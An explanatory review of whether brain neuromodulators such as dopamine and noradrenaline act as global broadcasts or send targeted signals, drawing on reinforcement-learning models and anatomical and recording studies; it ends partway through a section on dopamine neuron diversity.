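# Are neuromodulatory signals global broadcasts or targeted, heterogeneous codes?

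## What would it mean for a neuromodulator to be a broadcast?

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond and how they learn. An ordinary neurotransmitter excites or inhibits the next cell for a few milliseconds. A neuromodulator's effects can last much longer and depend on which receptors (the proteins that detect the chemical) the receiving cell carries. Most research concerns four neuromodulators: dopamine, noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine), serotonin and acetylcholine. Small clusters of neurons called nuclei supply each one to the rest of the brain. Dopamine comes mainly from two neighbouring midbrain areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. The locus coeruleus in the brainstem makes noradrenaline, the raphe nuclei along the brainstem's midline make serotonin, and the basal forebrain supplies the cortex with acetylcholine.

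These nuclei are tiny compared with the regions they project to. A rat's substantia nigra has about 12,000 dopamine neurons, and *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed* estimates that each forms between 102,000 and 245,000 synapses in the striatum, a large structure under the cortex that helps to select actions. Modellers long and naturally concluded that such a nucleus computes one number and sends it everywhere.

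A neuromodulator is a broadcast if the same signal reaches all its targets at the same time. It carries a targeted code if different neurons that release it send different signals to different targets. Calling a neuromodulatory system heterogeneous is a weaker claim. It means that the system's neurons differ reliably from each other, whether or not their targets receive different signals.

### Value and the reward prediction error

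The best-developed case for a broadcast concerns dopamine, and it borrows its mathematics from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward. The central quantity is value: the reward a learner expects from now on, with later reward counted for less. In symbols,

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

where r(t) is the reward in time step t, E stands for the average over what might happen, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The learner has only an estimate of this, written V̂. It could wait for all the rewards to come in and then correct itself, but it would have to remember which estimates needed correcting. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s, avoids the wait by checking each estimate against the next one:

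δ(t) = r(t) + γV̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

This δ is the reward prediction error (RPE), which is the reward received plus the new estimate of value minus the old estimate. The learner then shifts the old estimate by a fraction α of the error, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a monkey sees a light in the first step of a trial, nothing happens in the second, and a drop of juice worth 1 arrives in the third. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. The light comes at random times, so nothing predicts it, and the estimate from before the light stays at 0.

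On the first trial every estimate is 0, and the only error is at the juice: 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Half of that goes into the estimate for the moment just before the juice. On the second trial the juice produces an error of only 0.5, while the waiting step, in which nothing happens, now produces 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. By the third trial a small error of 0.20 has reached the light. After many trials the estimates settle at 1 just before the juice and 0.9 just after the light, and the errors are these:

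| | Light comes on | Wait | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | +0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice | +0.81 | 0 | −1 |

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this table closely. Before training, most of the cells fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, the burst came at the light and the juice had no effect. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have come, more than a second after the light and with no other event to mark the time.

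The bottom right cell of the table fits less well than the others. Dopamine neurons fire 3 to 5 impulses a second at rest, so a burst can triple the rate, but a dip can't take it below zero. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, argues that a pause is still easy for receiving neurons to detect because almost all the dopamine neurons pause together, and that the pause lasts longer when the disappointment is greater. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the resemblance between dopamine signals and RPEs one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, though they also list exceptions.

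### Why theorists expected one number

An animal has to choose between options that share no natural unit. Montague and Berns (2002), in *Neural Economics and the Biological Substrates of Valuation*, give examples: whether to chase new prey or keep eating the last kill, whether to keep drinking or look for food, and whether to run from the predator it sees or the one it hears. The nervous system must convert such options into a common currency before it can compare them. If that currency expresses value as a single number, the error in value is also a single number.

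The argument is sound for choice, but it does not establish what form the teaching signal takes. A brain could keep separate estimates for food and water, correct each using its own error, and convert them to a common scale only when it has to act.

The early recordings seemed to close that gap. In the 1997 paper, each type of response appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons, and the cells responded in much the same way to apple as to juice. Schultz later wrote that 75 to 80% of the neurons gave a stereotyped response to unexpected food or drink, a burst that began within a tenth of a second. He knew of no other brain structure with so many reward neurons and so little variety among them. But each response was still absent in between a fifth and nearly half of the cells, and later work found populations that behave differently.

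Anatomy also suggested a broadcast. In the model of Schultz and colleagues, inputs from many brain regions converge so heavily on the ventral tegmental area that they arrive there as a single number, and the outputs spread so widely that the error becomes available to all the structures that make predictions. *Emerging regenerative medicine and tissue engineering strategies for Parkinson’s disease*, a review of treatments, cites work in rodents in which one dopamine neuron's axon reached about 75,000 striatal neurons, or 2.7% of those on its side of the brain. But dopamine neurons differ in their reach. According to *Habitual behavior and dopamine cell vulnerability in Parkinson disease*, neurons of the ventral tegmental area make only about an eighth as many synapses as those that supply the upper striatum.

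A broadcast looked adequate as well as plausible because a single number can change many synapses in different ways. In the 1997 model, every synapse receives the same δ, but each connection's strength changes in proportion to δ multiplied by its own recent activity, so only recently active synapses change. Pennartz, in *The ascending neuromodulatory systems in learning by reinforcement*, identifies a diffusely broadcast reinforcement signal as a key assumption of such models. They were attractive because they broke no basic rule of neurophysiology, unlike back-propagation, the standard method for training artificial networks.

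There is also causal evidence from experiments on blocking, in which a rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound later added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment by Steinberg and colleagues in which optogenetically stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to make rats learn about the redundant cue. This stimulation drives many neurons at once, so the experiment shows that a crude, common pulse can produce learning. It does not show whether the brain normally sends such a pulse.

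Schultz and colleagues were more cautious in the founding paper than its reputation suggests. They wrote that a scalar signal (one number at each moment) may be enough only when choices are few, and that realistic behaviour "requires vector signaling of the type of rewards". With only a scalar error, an animal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Schultz and colleagues also thought that errors should go mainly to the regions that made the predictions, since otherwise one cortical region would have to deal with errors in another region's predictions.

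### Doya's proposal: one chemical, one setting

Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, extended the broadcast idea to all four chemicals, and he developed it in a longer paper of 2002. A learning algorithm has settings that an engineer usually tunes by hand. Doya suggested that the brain tunes them itself, and that the widely projecting neuromodulators do the work. Dopamine carries the error δ. Each of the others controls one setting:

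- Serotonin sets the discount factor γ. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its worth; at 0.5 it keeps 0.1%.
- Noradrenaline sets the inverse temperature β, which governs how strictly the learner picks the better option. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its merit). If two actions differ in merit by 1, the learner takes the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5.
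- Acetylcholine sets the learning rate α. A rate of 0.1 averages over roughly the last ten experiences.

In the textbook algorithm, each of these is a single setting for the whole learner, so a chemical that reaches most of the brain could plausibly control it. The proposal was also specific enough to test. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from an online textbook from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, lists experiments from several laboratories in which activating serotonin neurons made animals persist for delayed rewards, as the proposal predicts. But it also lists roles for serotonin in switching choices and adjusting the learning rate. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (2002) suggested a competing theory, in which a slow serotonin signal represents the long-run average rate of reward.

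Those two theories disagree about what the message is, but both assume that a whole neuromodulatory system sends a single message. Doya has since moved away from that assumption. In *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations*, Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021) call the serotonin system "by no means uniform" and report that it sends different messages to different targets.

### Where uniformity can fail

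Between a nucleus and a change in behaviour there are several places at which one signal could become many:

- where the axons go, and which cells they contact there
- when the neurons fire, and how strongly
- how much of the chemical each stretch of axon releases
- which receptors the receiving cells carry
- which synapses change as a result.

Only the first three places bear on whether a neuromodulator is a broadcast as defined above, because they determine what reaches the targets. The other two concern how the targets respond. Much confusion comes from assuming that the answer at one place also holds at another.

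Wu, Williams and Nathans (2014), in *Complete morphologies of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons in the mouse*, traced single acetylcholine neurons in full. In month-old mice the axons averaged 31 cm, with more than a thousand branch points, yet each covered only about 1.35 of the 130 cubic millimetres of cortex and hippocampus, or 1%. The territories overlap so much that any point lies within 47 to 69 of them. Cell bodies further to the side also tend to send axons further to the side. Anatomy alone cannot show whether this wiring delivers a broadcast or regional signals, because that depends on when the neurons fire. If they all fire together, their small territories add up to a broadcast, but if those at the side fire at different times from those near the middle, the signals are regional.

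Recordings of firing can't show whether a signal is a broadcast either, unless we also know where each neuron projects. Each striatal neuron is influenced by an estimated 95 to 194 dopamine neurons, according to the Parkinson's review. Suppose that 100 of them, all with equal influence, respond to the same drop of juice with an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a lot of variation. Suppose also that the strength of a neuron's response is unrelated to where its axon goes. The average of the 100 then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√100, or 0.05. Any two striatal cells would receive nearly the same blended signal, so the signal would be a broadcast even though the dopamine neurons were heterogeneous. But if strong responders project to one part of the striatum and weak responders to another, averaging within each part preserves the difference.

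The opposite mismatch also occurs. Montague and Berns describe an experiment in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate their own ventral tegmental area through an electrode. The first presses produced large surges of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum. Soon the surges were too small to detect, although the rats kept pressing and receiving current. Electrical stimulation is a poor stand-in for natural firing, so the gap may differ in size during ordinary behaviour. But such a gap could plausibly arise at the axon. *Axonal Modulation of Striatal Dopamine Release by Local γ-Aminobutyric Acid (GABA) Signalling* points out that a dopamine axon has around 100,000 varicosities, the swellings from which it releases dopamine, and that signals within the striatum could change its output there without changing the firing of the cell body.

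The same dopamine signal can have opposite effects on different cells. Schultz cites work in which dopamine helps to strengthen the cortical inputs of striatal cells with D1 receptors and to weaken those of cells with D2 receptors. Since the learning rule multiplies δ by local activity, even cells with the same receptors will learn different things from the same pulse. Evidence that dopamine affects learning differently in different places is therefore compatible with a perfect broadcast.

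### One number or several

A vector-valued signal consists of several numbers at each moment, each able to vary separately. Two targets are enough to show how it differs from a scalar. Suppose one stores an animal's estimate of the food at a certain place, the other stores its estimate of the water there, and both estimates are 1. The animal arrives and finds food worth 2 and water worth 1.

A scalar error is the total received minus the total expected, which here is 3 − 2 = +1. Both targets receive it, and both were active, so at a learning rate of 0.5 both estimates rise to 1.5. The total is now correct, so on the next visit the error is 0 and learning stops, with the food estimate too low and the water estimate too high. A thirsty animal will overrate the place by half. A vector error would be +1 for food and 0 for water, written (+1, 0). Over repeated visits the food estimate would climb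 to 2 and the water estimate would stay where it was. Starting from the same estimates, if the animal had instead found food worth 2 and no water, the scalar error would have been 0 and it would have learned nothing, while the vector error would have been (+1, −1).

A scalar learner could avoid the first problem if it sometimes met the cues for food and water separately, because then only one estimate would be active at a time. How much a single number limits learning therefore depends on how often the animal meets such cues together.

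A neuron can deliver different amounts of a neuromodulator to different regions without making the signal a vector. *Distribution of VGLUT3 in Highly Collateralized Axons* describes a serotonin neuron with 2,131 varicosities in the striatum and 311 in the prefrontal cortex. The striatum presumably gets more serotonin from it. But the same impulses travel to both regions, so unless something adjusts release locally, the neuron's serotonin output in the two regions rises and falls in a fixed proportion, and one number describes both.

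## Does the locus coeruleus send noradrenaline everywhere at once?

Of the four neuromodulators, noradrenaline long looked the most like a broadcast. Most of it comes from the locus coeruleus, which fills about 0.13 cubic millimetres in a mouse. Breton-Provencher, Drummond and Sur (2021), in *Locus Coeruleus Norepinephrine in Learned Behavior*, report about 3,000 neurons there in rodents and 50,000 in humans. *The Contribution of the Locus Coeruleus–Noradrenaline System Degeneration during the Progression of Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2022 review, gives about 1,500 for the rat and 10,000 to 15,000 for humans. The rodent figures may differ because some counts cover one side of the brain and others both, but that can't fully explain the difference between the human figures. By any of these counts, very few cells serve the cortex, the cerebellum, the brainstem and the spinal cord.

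According to Breton-Provencher and colleagues, up to 111 brain regions send input to the locus coeruleus, and researchers traditionally assumed that it mixed all this input and released noradrenaline uniformly. *Cellular composition and circuit organization of the locus coeruleus of adult mice* (McKinney, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that many also believed the neurons were synchronized by gap junctions, which let current pass directly from one cell to the next and were thought to join the neurons into a single unit.

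A broadcast also suited the best-known function of the locus coeruleus, regulating arousal. Its neurons are silent in REM sleep, fire a little in non-REM sleep and fire most during waking, and strongly stimulating them with light wakes a sleeping animal. Since an animal usually wakes up as a whole, a single signal to the whole brain seems enough. The one clear anatomical exception to a broadcast is the striatum, which receives little noradrenaline although it is the main target of dopamine.

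### What single axons show

In *Viral-genetic tracing of the input-output organization of a central noradrenaline circuit*, Schwarz, Miyamichi and colleagues (2015) used viruses to label locus coeruleus neurons and trace how they divide up their target regions. The labelled neurons had highly branched axons that reached many functionally unrelated regions, as a broadcast would require. But a group of neurons can cover the whole brain even if each neuron covers only part of it.

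To separate those possibilities, Kebschull, Garcia da Silva and colleagues (2016), in *High-Throughput Mapping of Single-Neuron Projections by Sequencing of Barcoded RNA*, developed MAPseq. They gave neurons random RNA sequences as barcodes, and copies of each barcode spread along the neuron's axon. They then dissected the possible target areas and sequenced the RNA in each one. If a barcode turns up in two areas but not in a third, the neuron presumably projects only to those two of the three. Individual locus coeruleus neurons had preferred targets in the cortex, and their projection patterns varied from neuron to neuron.

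MAPseq can't resolve anything much finer than a millimetre. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* (Su, Kosillo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture so far, with complete reconstructions of 132 neurons from four mice. The axons averaged 34 cm. The longest, at 70 cm, is the longest neuron reported in a mouse, as far as Su and colleagues know. The axons branched about 18 times per centimetre, compared with 33 in a set of 1,549 other neurons. An average axon would therefore have about 600 branch points, while the acetylcholine axons of similar length that Wu and colleagues traced had more than a thousand.

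Despite their long axons, most neurons had one main target rather than covering the whole brain. That target was the cortex, the thalamus and midbrain, the cerebellum, the brainstem or the spinal cord. Neurons that supplied one part of the forebrain often supplied other parts of it too, but neurons tended not to supply both the forebrain and either the brainstem or the spinal cord.

Within its main target, though, an axon spread through a large volume without clearly favouring any part of it. In the cortex, single neurons usually reached neighbouring areas, and Su and colleagues found no evidence that they consistently linked distant areas with related functions. A simple model in which axons take random paths along the available routes, constrained by their length, reproduced the basic features of the projections. So the wiring separates the cortex from the spinal cord quite well, but it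 probably doesn't give each cortical area its own dedicated input.

### A gradient is not a set of modules

The position of a neuron's cell body partly predicts where its axon goes. Neurons near the top (dorsal) part of the locus coeruleus mostly supply the forebrain, and those near the bottom (ventral) part mostly supply the hindbrain and spinal cord. Su and colleagues confirmed this pattern with a separate method, by injecting viruses into six target regions and checking where the labelled cells were in the locus coeruleus.

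Gene expression follows nearly the same order. Su and colleagues measured it in 4,743 noradrenaline neurons and looked for clusters that would indicate distinct cell types, but a single cluster fitted best. Within it, the activity of many genes rose or fell smoothly, including genes that help guide growing axons. In gene expression, neurons projecting to the cortex resembled dorsal cells, those projecting to the spinal cord resembled ventral cells, and those projecting to the cerebellum were in between. The directions in which gene expression and projections changed most were only 20 degrees apart.

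Many researchers describe the locus coeruleus as modular, including Chandler, Jensen and colleagues in their 2019 review, *Redefining Noradrenergic Neuromodulation of Behavior: Impacts of a Modular Locus Coeruleus Architecture*. If it were modular, each neuron would belong to one group, and the groups would have boundaries. In a gradient, neighbouring neurons are similar and the difference grows with distance, so any boundary is arbitrary.

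This matters for how many signals the nucleus can send. Let x be a neuron's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and suppose that firing changes in a straight line between the two ends:

f(x, t) = a(t) + b(t)x

Here a(t) is the firing rate at the bottom and b(t) is the difference in rate between the top and bottom. If b is always 0, the nucleus broadcasts the same signal to all its targets. If b varies, the nucleus sends two numbers, however many targets it has, and a region supplied from the middle always gets a blend of what the two ends send. Five modules with separate inputs could instead send five unrelated numbers. Smooth variation in gene expression doesn't guarantee that firing follows this equation.

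Locus coeruleus neurons can fall into distinct types by shape even though their gene expression varies smoothly. McKinney and colleagues sorted 666 of the neurons by shape and found two types: 62% had several main dendrites (the branches that receive input) around a rounded or triangular body, and 38% were spindle-shaped. The two types also differed in their electrical properties, and each seemed to be concentrated in certain parts of the nucleus.

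A gradient can also look like modules if an experimenter samples only its ends. Anyone who labels the locus coeruleus neurons that project to the frontal cortex in one group of animals, and those that project to the spinal cord in another, will find two populations that differ in position, gene expression and firing, even if a continuous series of cells lies between them.

### How often do the neurons fire together?

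Recordings from adult mice suggest that gap junctions between locus coeruleus neurons are less extensive than was believed. McKinney and colleagues recorded from up to eight neurons at a time in brain slices and tested 1,503 pairs for direct electrical coupling. They found it in 65 pairs (4.3%), mostly between close neighbours of the same type. They detected no fast excitatory synapses between the neurons. If the whole nucleus fires at once, the most likely cause is therefore input that reaches many of its neurons together.

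Recordings from rats under urethane anaesthesia suggested that the locus coeruleus doesn't usually send noradrenaline everywhere at once. Among 3,164 pairs of neurons, only 15% fired in synchrony spontaneously and 16% in response to stimulation, and the correlations between their spike counts were close to zero. Even slow fluctuations in firing, over seconds to minutes, were not synchronised. Small groups did fire together, and their membership was somewhat related to where in the forebrain the cells projected. *Distinct ensembles in the noradrenergic locus coeruleus are associated with diverse cortical states* (Noei, Zouridis et al., 2022) later linked different groups to different patterns of cortical activity.

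These numbers look fatal to a broadcast, but weak correlations between pairs can coexist with a strong shared signal. Suppose that every pair has the same correlation ρ, and that two target regions each average the output of n different neurons. The correlation between the two averages is then

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A ρ of 0.02 would be hard to tell from zero in a single pair of neurons. Yet if each region receives input from 100 such neurons, the two regions' signals correlate at 0.67, and with 500 neurons each they correlate at 0.91, because the independent noise averages out and the small common part remains. So the rat recordings are evidence against a broadcast mainly because the synchrony was concentrated in particular groups, and less because it was rare. Anaesthesia is another reason for caution, since it removes the changes in arousal and behaviour during which a common signal would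 be most likely to appear.

Su and colleagues recorded from awake mice during a choice task. After a go cue, a mouse could lick a left or right tube, each of which delivered water with a certain probability. The probabilities changed every so often, so the mouse had to keep learning which side was better. Su and colleagues made the noradrenaline neurons sensitive to light, which let them confirm the identity of 241 cells in 19 mice.

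In the 300 milliseconds after the go cue, 240 of the 241 neurons fired faster than before it. A believer in the broadcast could hardly ask for more. But the same neurons diverged at other moments of the trial:

| Moment | Towards the top of the nucleus | Towards the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Before the go cue | Weaker link with ignored cues | Higher firing when the mouse is about to ignore the cue |
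| Just after the go cue | Stronger response when the mouse switches sides | Stronger response when it stays with the same side |
| After the outcome | More neurons excited by reward | More neurons excited by the absence of reward |

These are tendencies, and most of the variation between neurons has some source other than their place on the gradient. In a straight-line fit, position explained about 15% of the variation in how neurons' firing related to ignored cues, and about 17% for switching. When Su and colleagues instead predicted each neuron's behaviour from its nearest neighbours, position explained about 6% for ignored cues and nothing for switching. Errors in locating the cells would weaken the relationship, so the true figures may be higher.

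The responses to outcomes are the most relevant to learning. Suppose a mouse expects 0.8 of a reward from the left tube and gets nothing. Its reward prediction error (RPE) is −0.8. If it had expected only 0.2, the error would have been −0.2. A neuron that signals RPE should respond differently in these two cases, and some of the neurons did. Reward excited them, and they fired less the more reward the mouse had expected. Others fired when reward failed to come, largely regardless of what the mouse had expected.

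The cortex receives mostly the first kind of signal. Su and colleagues identified neurons with axons in the cortex by stimulating those axons and detecting the impulse that travelled back to the cell body. These neurons tended to follow RPE more than the population as a whole did. In seven mice, recordings through an optical fibre in the prelimbic cortex, a frontal area that the mice need for this task, showed that the noradrenaline axons there also followed RPE after the outcome and were more active when the mice switched sides.

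This is good evidence for a targeted code as defined earlier, because it combines a difference in firing with a difference in destination. The evidence is strongest for the cortex, where Su and colleagues measured the arriving signal directly. The inference that the spinal cord receives a different signal rests on the location of the ventral cells. The cortex may not learn from the signal it receives, even though that signal correlates with RPE.

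The result also fits poorly with Doya's proposal that dopamine carries the error and noradrenaline controls how strictly the learner picks the better option. Su and colleagues suggest instead that dopamine carries RPE to the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. Relatively little dopamine reaches the cortex in rodents, so noradrenaline may supply a similar error there, perhaps so that the two regions can learn over different timescales.

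### Switching on one pathway at a time

Hirschberg, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Functional dichotomy in spinal- vs prefrontal-projecting locus coeruleus modules*, tested whether the nucleus works as "a single global effector or as discrete modules". They injected a virus into either the lower spinal cord or the prefrontal cortex of rats. Axon endings took up the virus and carried it back to the locus coeruleus, where it made the noradrenaline neurons produce an artificial receptor. An otherwise inactive drug could then excite only those neurons. The method captured about 380 cells on each side that project to the spinal cord and 361 that project to the prefrontal cortex.

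Exciting the spinal group reduced pain. Half an hour after the drug, the rats took 11.6 seconds to withdraw a hind paw from heat, compared with 7.6 seconds in untreated rats. Only the paw on the injected side was affected. Applying the drug directly to the spinal cord roughly halved the response of neurons there to a painful pinch, and blocking one type of noradrenaline receptor abolished this effect. In rats with a damaged nerve, the force needed to make them withdraw a paw rose from 1.2 to 11.7 grams.

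Exciting the prefrontal group had no effect on reactions to heat. The rats came to avoid the chamber in which they had received the drug, spent 63% less time in the exposed centre of an open arena and stayed still for twice as long. In rats with nerve damage, exciting this group also made spontaneous pain worse. Exciting the spinal group caused neither the avoidance nor the anxious behaviour in the arena.

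Drugs that raise noradrenaline throughout the nervous system relieve pain but often cause anxiety and disturbed sleep, so the separation could matter for treatment. However, the experiment is a weaker test of the broadcast idea than it looks, because the spinal cord and the prefrontal cortex do different things. Even if the two groups always fired in unison in normal life, exciting one alone would produce only the effects of its own target. The result therefore shows that the pathways can be activated separately, but leaves open whether the brain does so. The stimulation was also strong. When Hirschberg and colleagues made neurons throughout the nucleus sensitive to the drug, the same dose raised their firing from about 1.5 to 15 impulses per second, and rates of 5 to 10 are already unpleasant.

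One incidental observation hints at how the groups might naturally become active at different times. The drug excited half of 24 recorded neurons but slowed another six. Hirschberg and colleagues think that these six lacked the artificial receptor and that noradrenaline from their excited neighbours inhibited them. If this happens in ordinary behaviour, strong activity in one group would tend to silence others.

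Akira Uematsu, Joshua Johansen and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, combining a similar intervention with recordings of natural firing. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock, then played the tone without the shock until the fear faded, a process called extinction. They used light-sensitive proteins to silence either the neurons that projected to the amygdala, a region central to fear learning, or those that projected to the infralimbic cortex, a prefrontal region involved in extinction. The amygdala group promoted fear learning and the prefrontal group promoted extinction. Johansen calls them "pro-fear and anti-fear populations" in the announcement from RIKEN (2017), the Japanese institute where the team worked.

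The timing of the silencing mattered. *Persistent activation of central amygdala CRF neurons helps drive the immediate fear extinction deficit*, a later paper on fear learning, describes how silencing the amygdala projections during extinction training did not change the training but made the rats remember it better afterwards. Silencing either group only during the later memory test had no effect. So the neurons seem to influence what the animal learns, not just how frightened it is at that moment.

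In *Noradrenergic Modulation of Fear Conditioning and Extinction*, Giustino and Maren (2018) argue that noradrenaline favours fear when arousal is high, by strengthening the amygdala and weakening the prefrontal cortex, and favours extinction when arousal is low, by supporting the prefrontal cortex. A single signal could produce both effects if its level varied and the two regions responded to that level differently.

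That account alone doesn't easily explain Uematsu's recordings, in which some neurons responded to the tone after fear learning and others only during extinction. But the team recorded only ten firmly identified noradrenaline neurons throughout learning. There is also some doubt about how separate the two populations are. When the team injected one tracer into the amygdala of mice and another into the infralimbic cortex, fewer than 10% of the cells labelled by one tracer contained the other. Injecting both tracers into the same place gave an overlap of about 80%, so the tracers worked. But low overlap doesn't require dedicated pathways, because if axons wander through the forebrain more or less at random, as in Su's model, few of them will pass through two small injection sites.

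### The common signal in the cortex

The best evidence for a shared signal comes from Collins, Francis and colleagues (2023), in *Cholinergic and noradrenergic axonal activity contains a behavioral-state signal that is coordinated*. They used a microscope with a very wide field of view to image calcium, which rises when an axon is active, at several places in the cortex at once. The mice had no task, and they rested, twitched their whiskers and sometimes walked on a wheel while cameras tracked their faces and pupils.

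Collins and colleagues imaged 283 segments of noradrenaline axon, up to 4 mm apart, in six mice. Activity was very similar across segments. It rose sharply as the whiskers began to move, and a typical segment responded to 74% of long bouts of whisking and 47% of brief twitches. Fluorescence that does not depend on calcium did not change in this way, which rules out brain movement under the microscope as the explanation.

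Collins and colleagues imaged 397 segments of acetylcholine axons in other mice. Activity in these axons also rose and fell together across the cortex, but with a different time course. Two to three seconds into a long bout of whisking, noradrenaline activity had dropped to 11% of its peak, while acetylcholine activity was still at 93%. Noradrenaline activity seems to mark the change of state, while acetylcholine activity seems to last as long as the state does.

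The coordination was incomplete, as some axons of both kinds also varied in ways that had no apparent link to arousal or movement. Even so, Collins and colleagues conclude that a global component dominates during spontaneous behaviour, and their data support this conclusion.

These results support the idea of a broadcast, at least across the upper surface of the cortex. According to Su's map, the axons there come mainly from the dorsal part of the locus coeruleus, and single neurons often supply neighbouring cortical areas. Some of the axon segments with similar activity may have been branches of the same cell. A signal can therefore be uniform across several millimetres of cortex and still differ from what the spinal cord receives. The mice also had no task, and without choices or rewards they had little occasion to produce the differences that Su and colleagues saw after outcomes.

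### Global for arousal, local for learning?

The two sets of findings are compatible if the noradrenaline signal at each target is a sum:

n(i, t) = g(t) + l(i, t)

where g is the same for every target and l depends on the target i. When the mouse hears the go cue or starts to whisk, g is large and the nucleus behaves like a broadcast. When the outcome of a choice arrives, l takes over. On this view, asking whether noradrenaline is a broadcast has no general answer, because the balance shifts within a few seconds.

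The balance also appears to depend on how intense an event is. In Uematsu's rats, tones that signalled danger or safety activated moderate numbers of neurons in differing combinations, but the shock activated most of them. In one group of heavily trained rats, 79% of 24 identified neurons responded to the shock and 46% to the tone. McKinney and colleagues interpret such results as a switch from a discrete mode to a global broadcast in more demanding situations. Shared input could produce this switch without a dedicated mechanism, because a weak input would make only the most excitable or best-connected cells fire, while a strong one would make nearly all of them fire.

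Regions that receive noradrenaline need a way to distinguish its arousal signal from its prediction-error signal. If the cortex treats both as prediction errors, the burst at the go cue should register as a positive error and change recently active synapses on every trial, whatever the outcome. Timing might prevent this. The arousal response is brief, and in Su's task the reward came after a fixed delay, so the cortex could in principle learn only from noradrenaline released after the outcome. Outside the laboratory, a reward and a startling noise can occur together, and timing alone would not separate the two signals.

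Neither Collins nor Su recorded noradrenaline axons in the cortex and the spinal cord at the same time. Recording both in a mouse that is learning while its arousal changes would measure g and l directly. If the axons in both places responded alike to the go cue but differently after the reward, the mixed account would pass its hardest test. If their activity rose and fell together throughout, the differences between cell bodies would have to average out before reaching the targets.

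## Do dopamine neurons all report the same thing?

Early recordings from monkeys suggested that most dopamine neurons respond to reward in much the same way, but cells with similar bursts can still compute different things. Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, compared the cells more closely and found strong evidence that they are uniform. They recorded from the lateral part of the ventral tegmental area in mice and identified the dopamine neurons by optotagging, the light-based method that Su and colleagues used for noradrenaline neurons.

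The task was classical conditioning, in which an animal's behaviour has no effect on what it receives. Thirsty mice got drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. On about half the trials the water came without warning. On most of the others, an odour told the mouse when water would come but not how much. The largest drop added only 2 impulses per second to the firing of the weakest responders and almost 30 to that of the strongest. But the curve relating firing to drop size had the same shape in nearly every cell. If f(r) is the average response to an unexpected reward of size r, neuron i's response was roughly

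αᵢ × f(r)

where αᵢ is a fixed number for that neuron. Across 40 neurons, this formula explained an average of 84% of the variation in a cell's responses. Giving each neuron its own threshold as well did not improve the fit.

Expectation reduced the responses in proportion to α. When the odour came first, the response to a 2.5-microlitre drop fell from 3.3 to 1.5 impulses per second in one weakly responding neuron and from 7.5 to 3 in a stronger one, reductions of about 55% and 60%.

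In a second group of mice, the drop size stayed the same but different odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. If the water is worth 1 and the mouse expects it with probability p, the RPE when it arrives is 1 − p. Compared with a completely unexpected reward, the response should therefore shrink by 10%, 50% and 90%. Across 31 neurons it shrank by about 8%, 54% and 80%.

These neurons differ only in how strongly they respond, so they can still broadcast the same signal. A target receives the same function of reward and expectation, multiplied by a constant, whichever neurons supply it. The neurons' random fluctuations from trial to trial were also strongly correlated, which suggests that they share inputs. Since averaging can't remove shared noise, Eshel and colleagues suggest that a receiving neuron may need only one dopamine input to get the signal.

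However, the task made uniformity easy to find. Eshel and colleagues varied mainly the size of the reward and how strongly the mouse expected it, both of which affect RPE. If a neuron also responded to running speed or location, that response would probably not have been detected. They acknowledge that a more complex task, or another part of the midbrain, might show more diversity.

### Air puffs

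An unexpected unpleasant event is worse than nothing, so it should suppress a neuron that signals RPE. *How do dopamine neurons represent positive and negative motivational events?* (Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2009) tested this in monkeys using liquid rewards, puffs of air to the face, and cues that predicted each. Cues for the air puff suppressed some dopamine neurons, as expected, but excited others that were also excited by cues for reward. The neurons excited by both tended to lie towards the top and side of the substantia nigra, while the suppressed neurons lay lower and closer to the midline, some of them in the ventral tegmental area.

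The title *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals* implies that separate kinds of cell carry the two signals. *Dopamine in motivational control* (Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2010) went further, proposing that several types of dopamine neuron belong to distinct brain networks.

As in the locus coeruleus, two types of neuron may turn out to be the ends of a gradient. When Eshel's mice received air puffs, the neurons that responded most to reward tended to be suppressed most, while those that responded weakly to reward were weakly suppressed or even slightly excited.

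Air puffs also make a noise. In Eshel's mice, a brief excitation came before the suppression, possibly because the air valve sounded like the water valve. Some of the excitation that researchers attribute to unpleasant events may therefore be a response to a sudden sound.

### A task with more to respond to

*Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons* (Engelhard, Finkelstein et al., 2019) used a much richer task. Twenty mice ran on a ball through a virtual corridor, where white towers appeared briefly on the left and right. At the end, a mouse received water if it turned towards the side where more towers had appeared. The mice chose correctly 78% of the time. Engelhard and colleagues imaged calcium in 303 dopamine neurons through a lens implanted above the midbrain. All but 11 were in the ventral tegmental area.

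While the mice were in the corridor, the neurons had little in common:

| What the activity depended on | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Movement (speed, acceleration or direction of view) | 45% |
| Whether the last trial brought a reward | 31% |
| Position in the corridor | 30% |
| The towers | 25% |
| Whether the mouse would go on to choose correctly | 23% |

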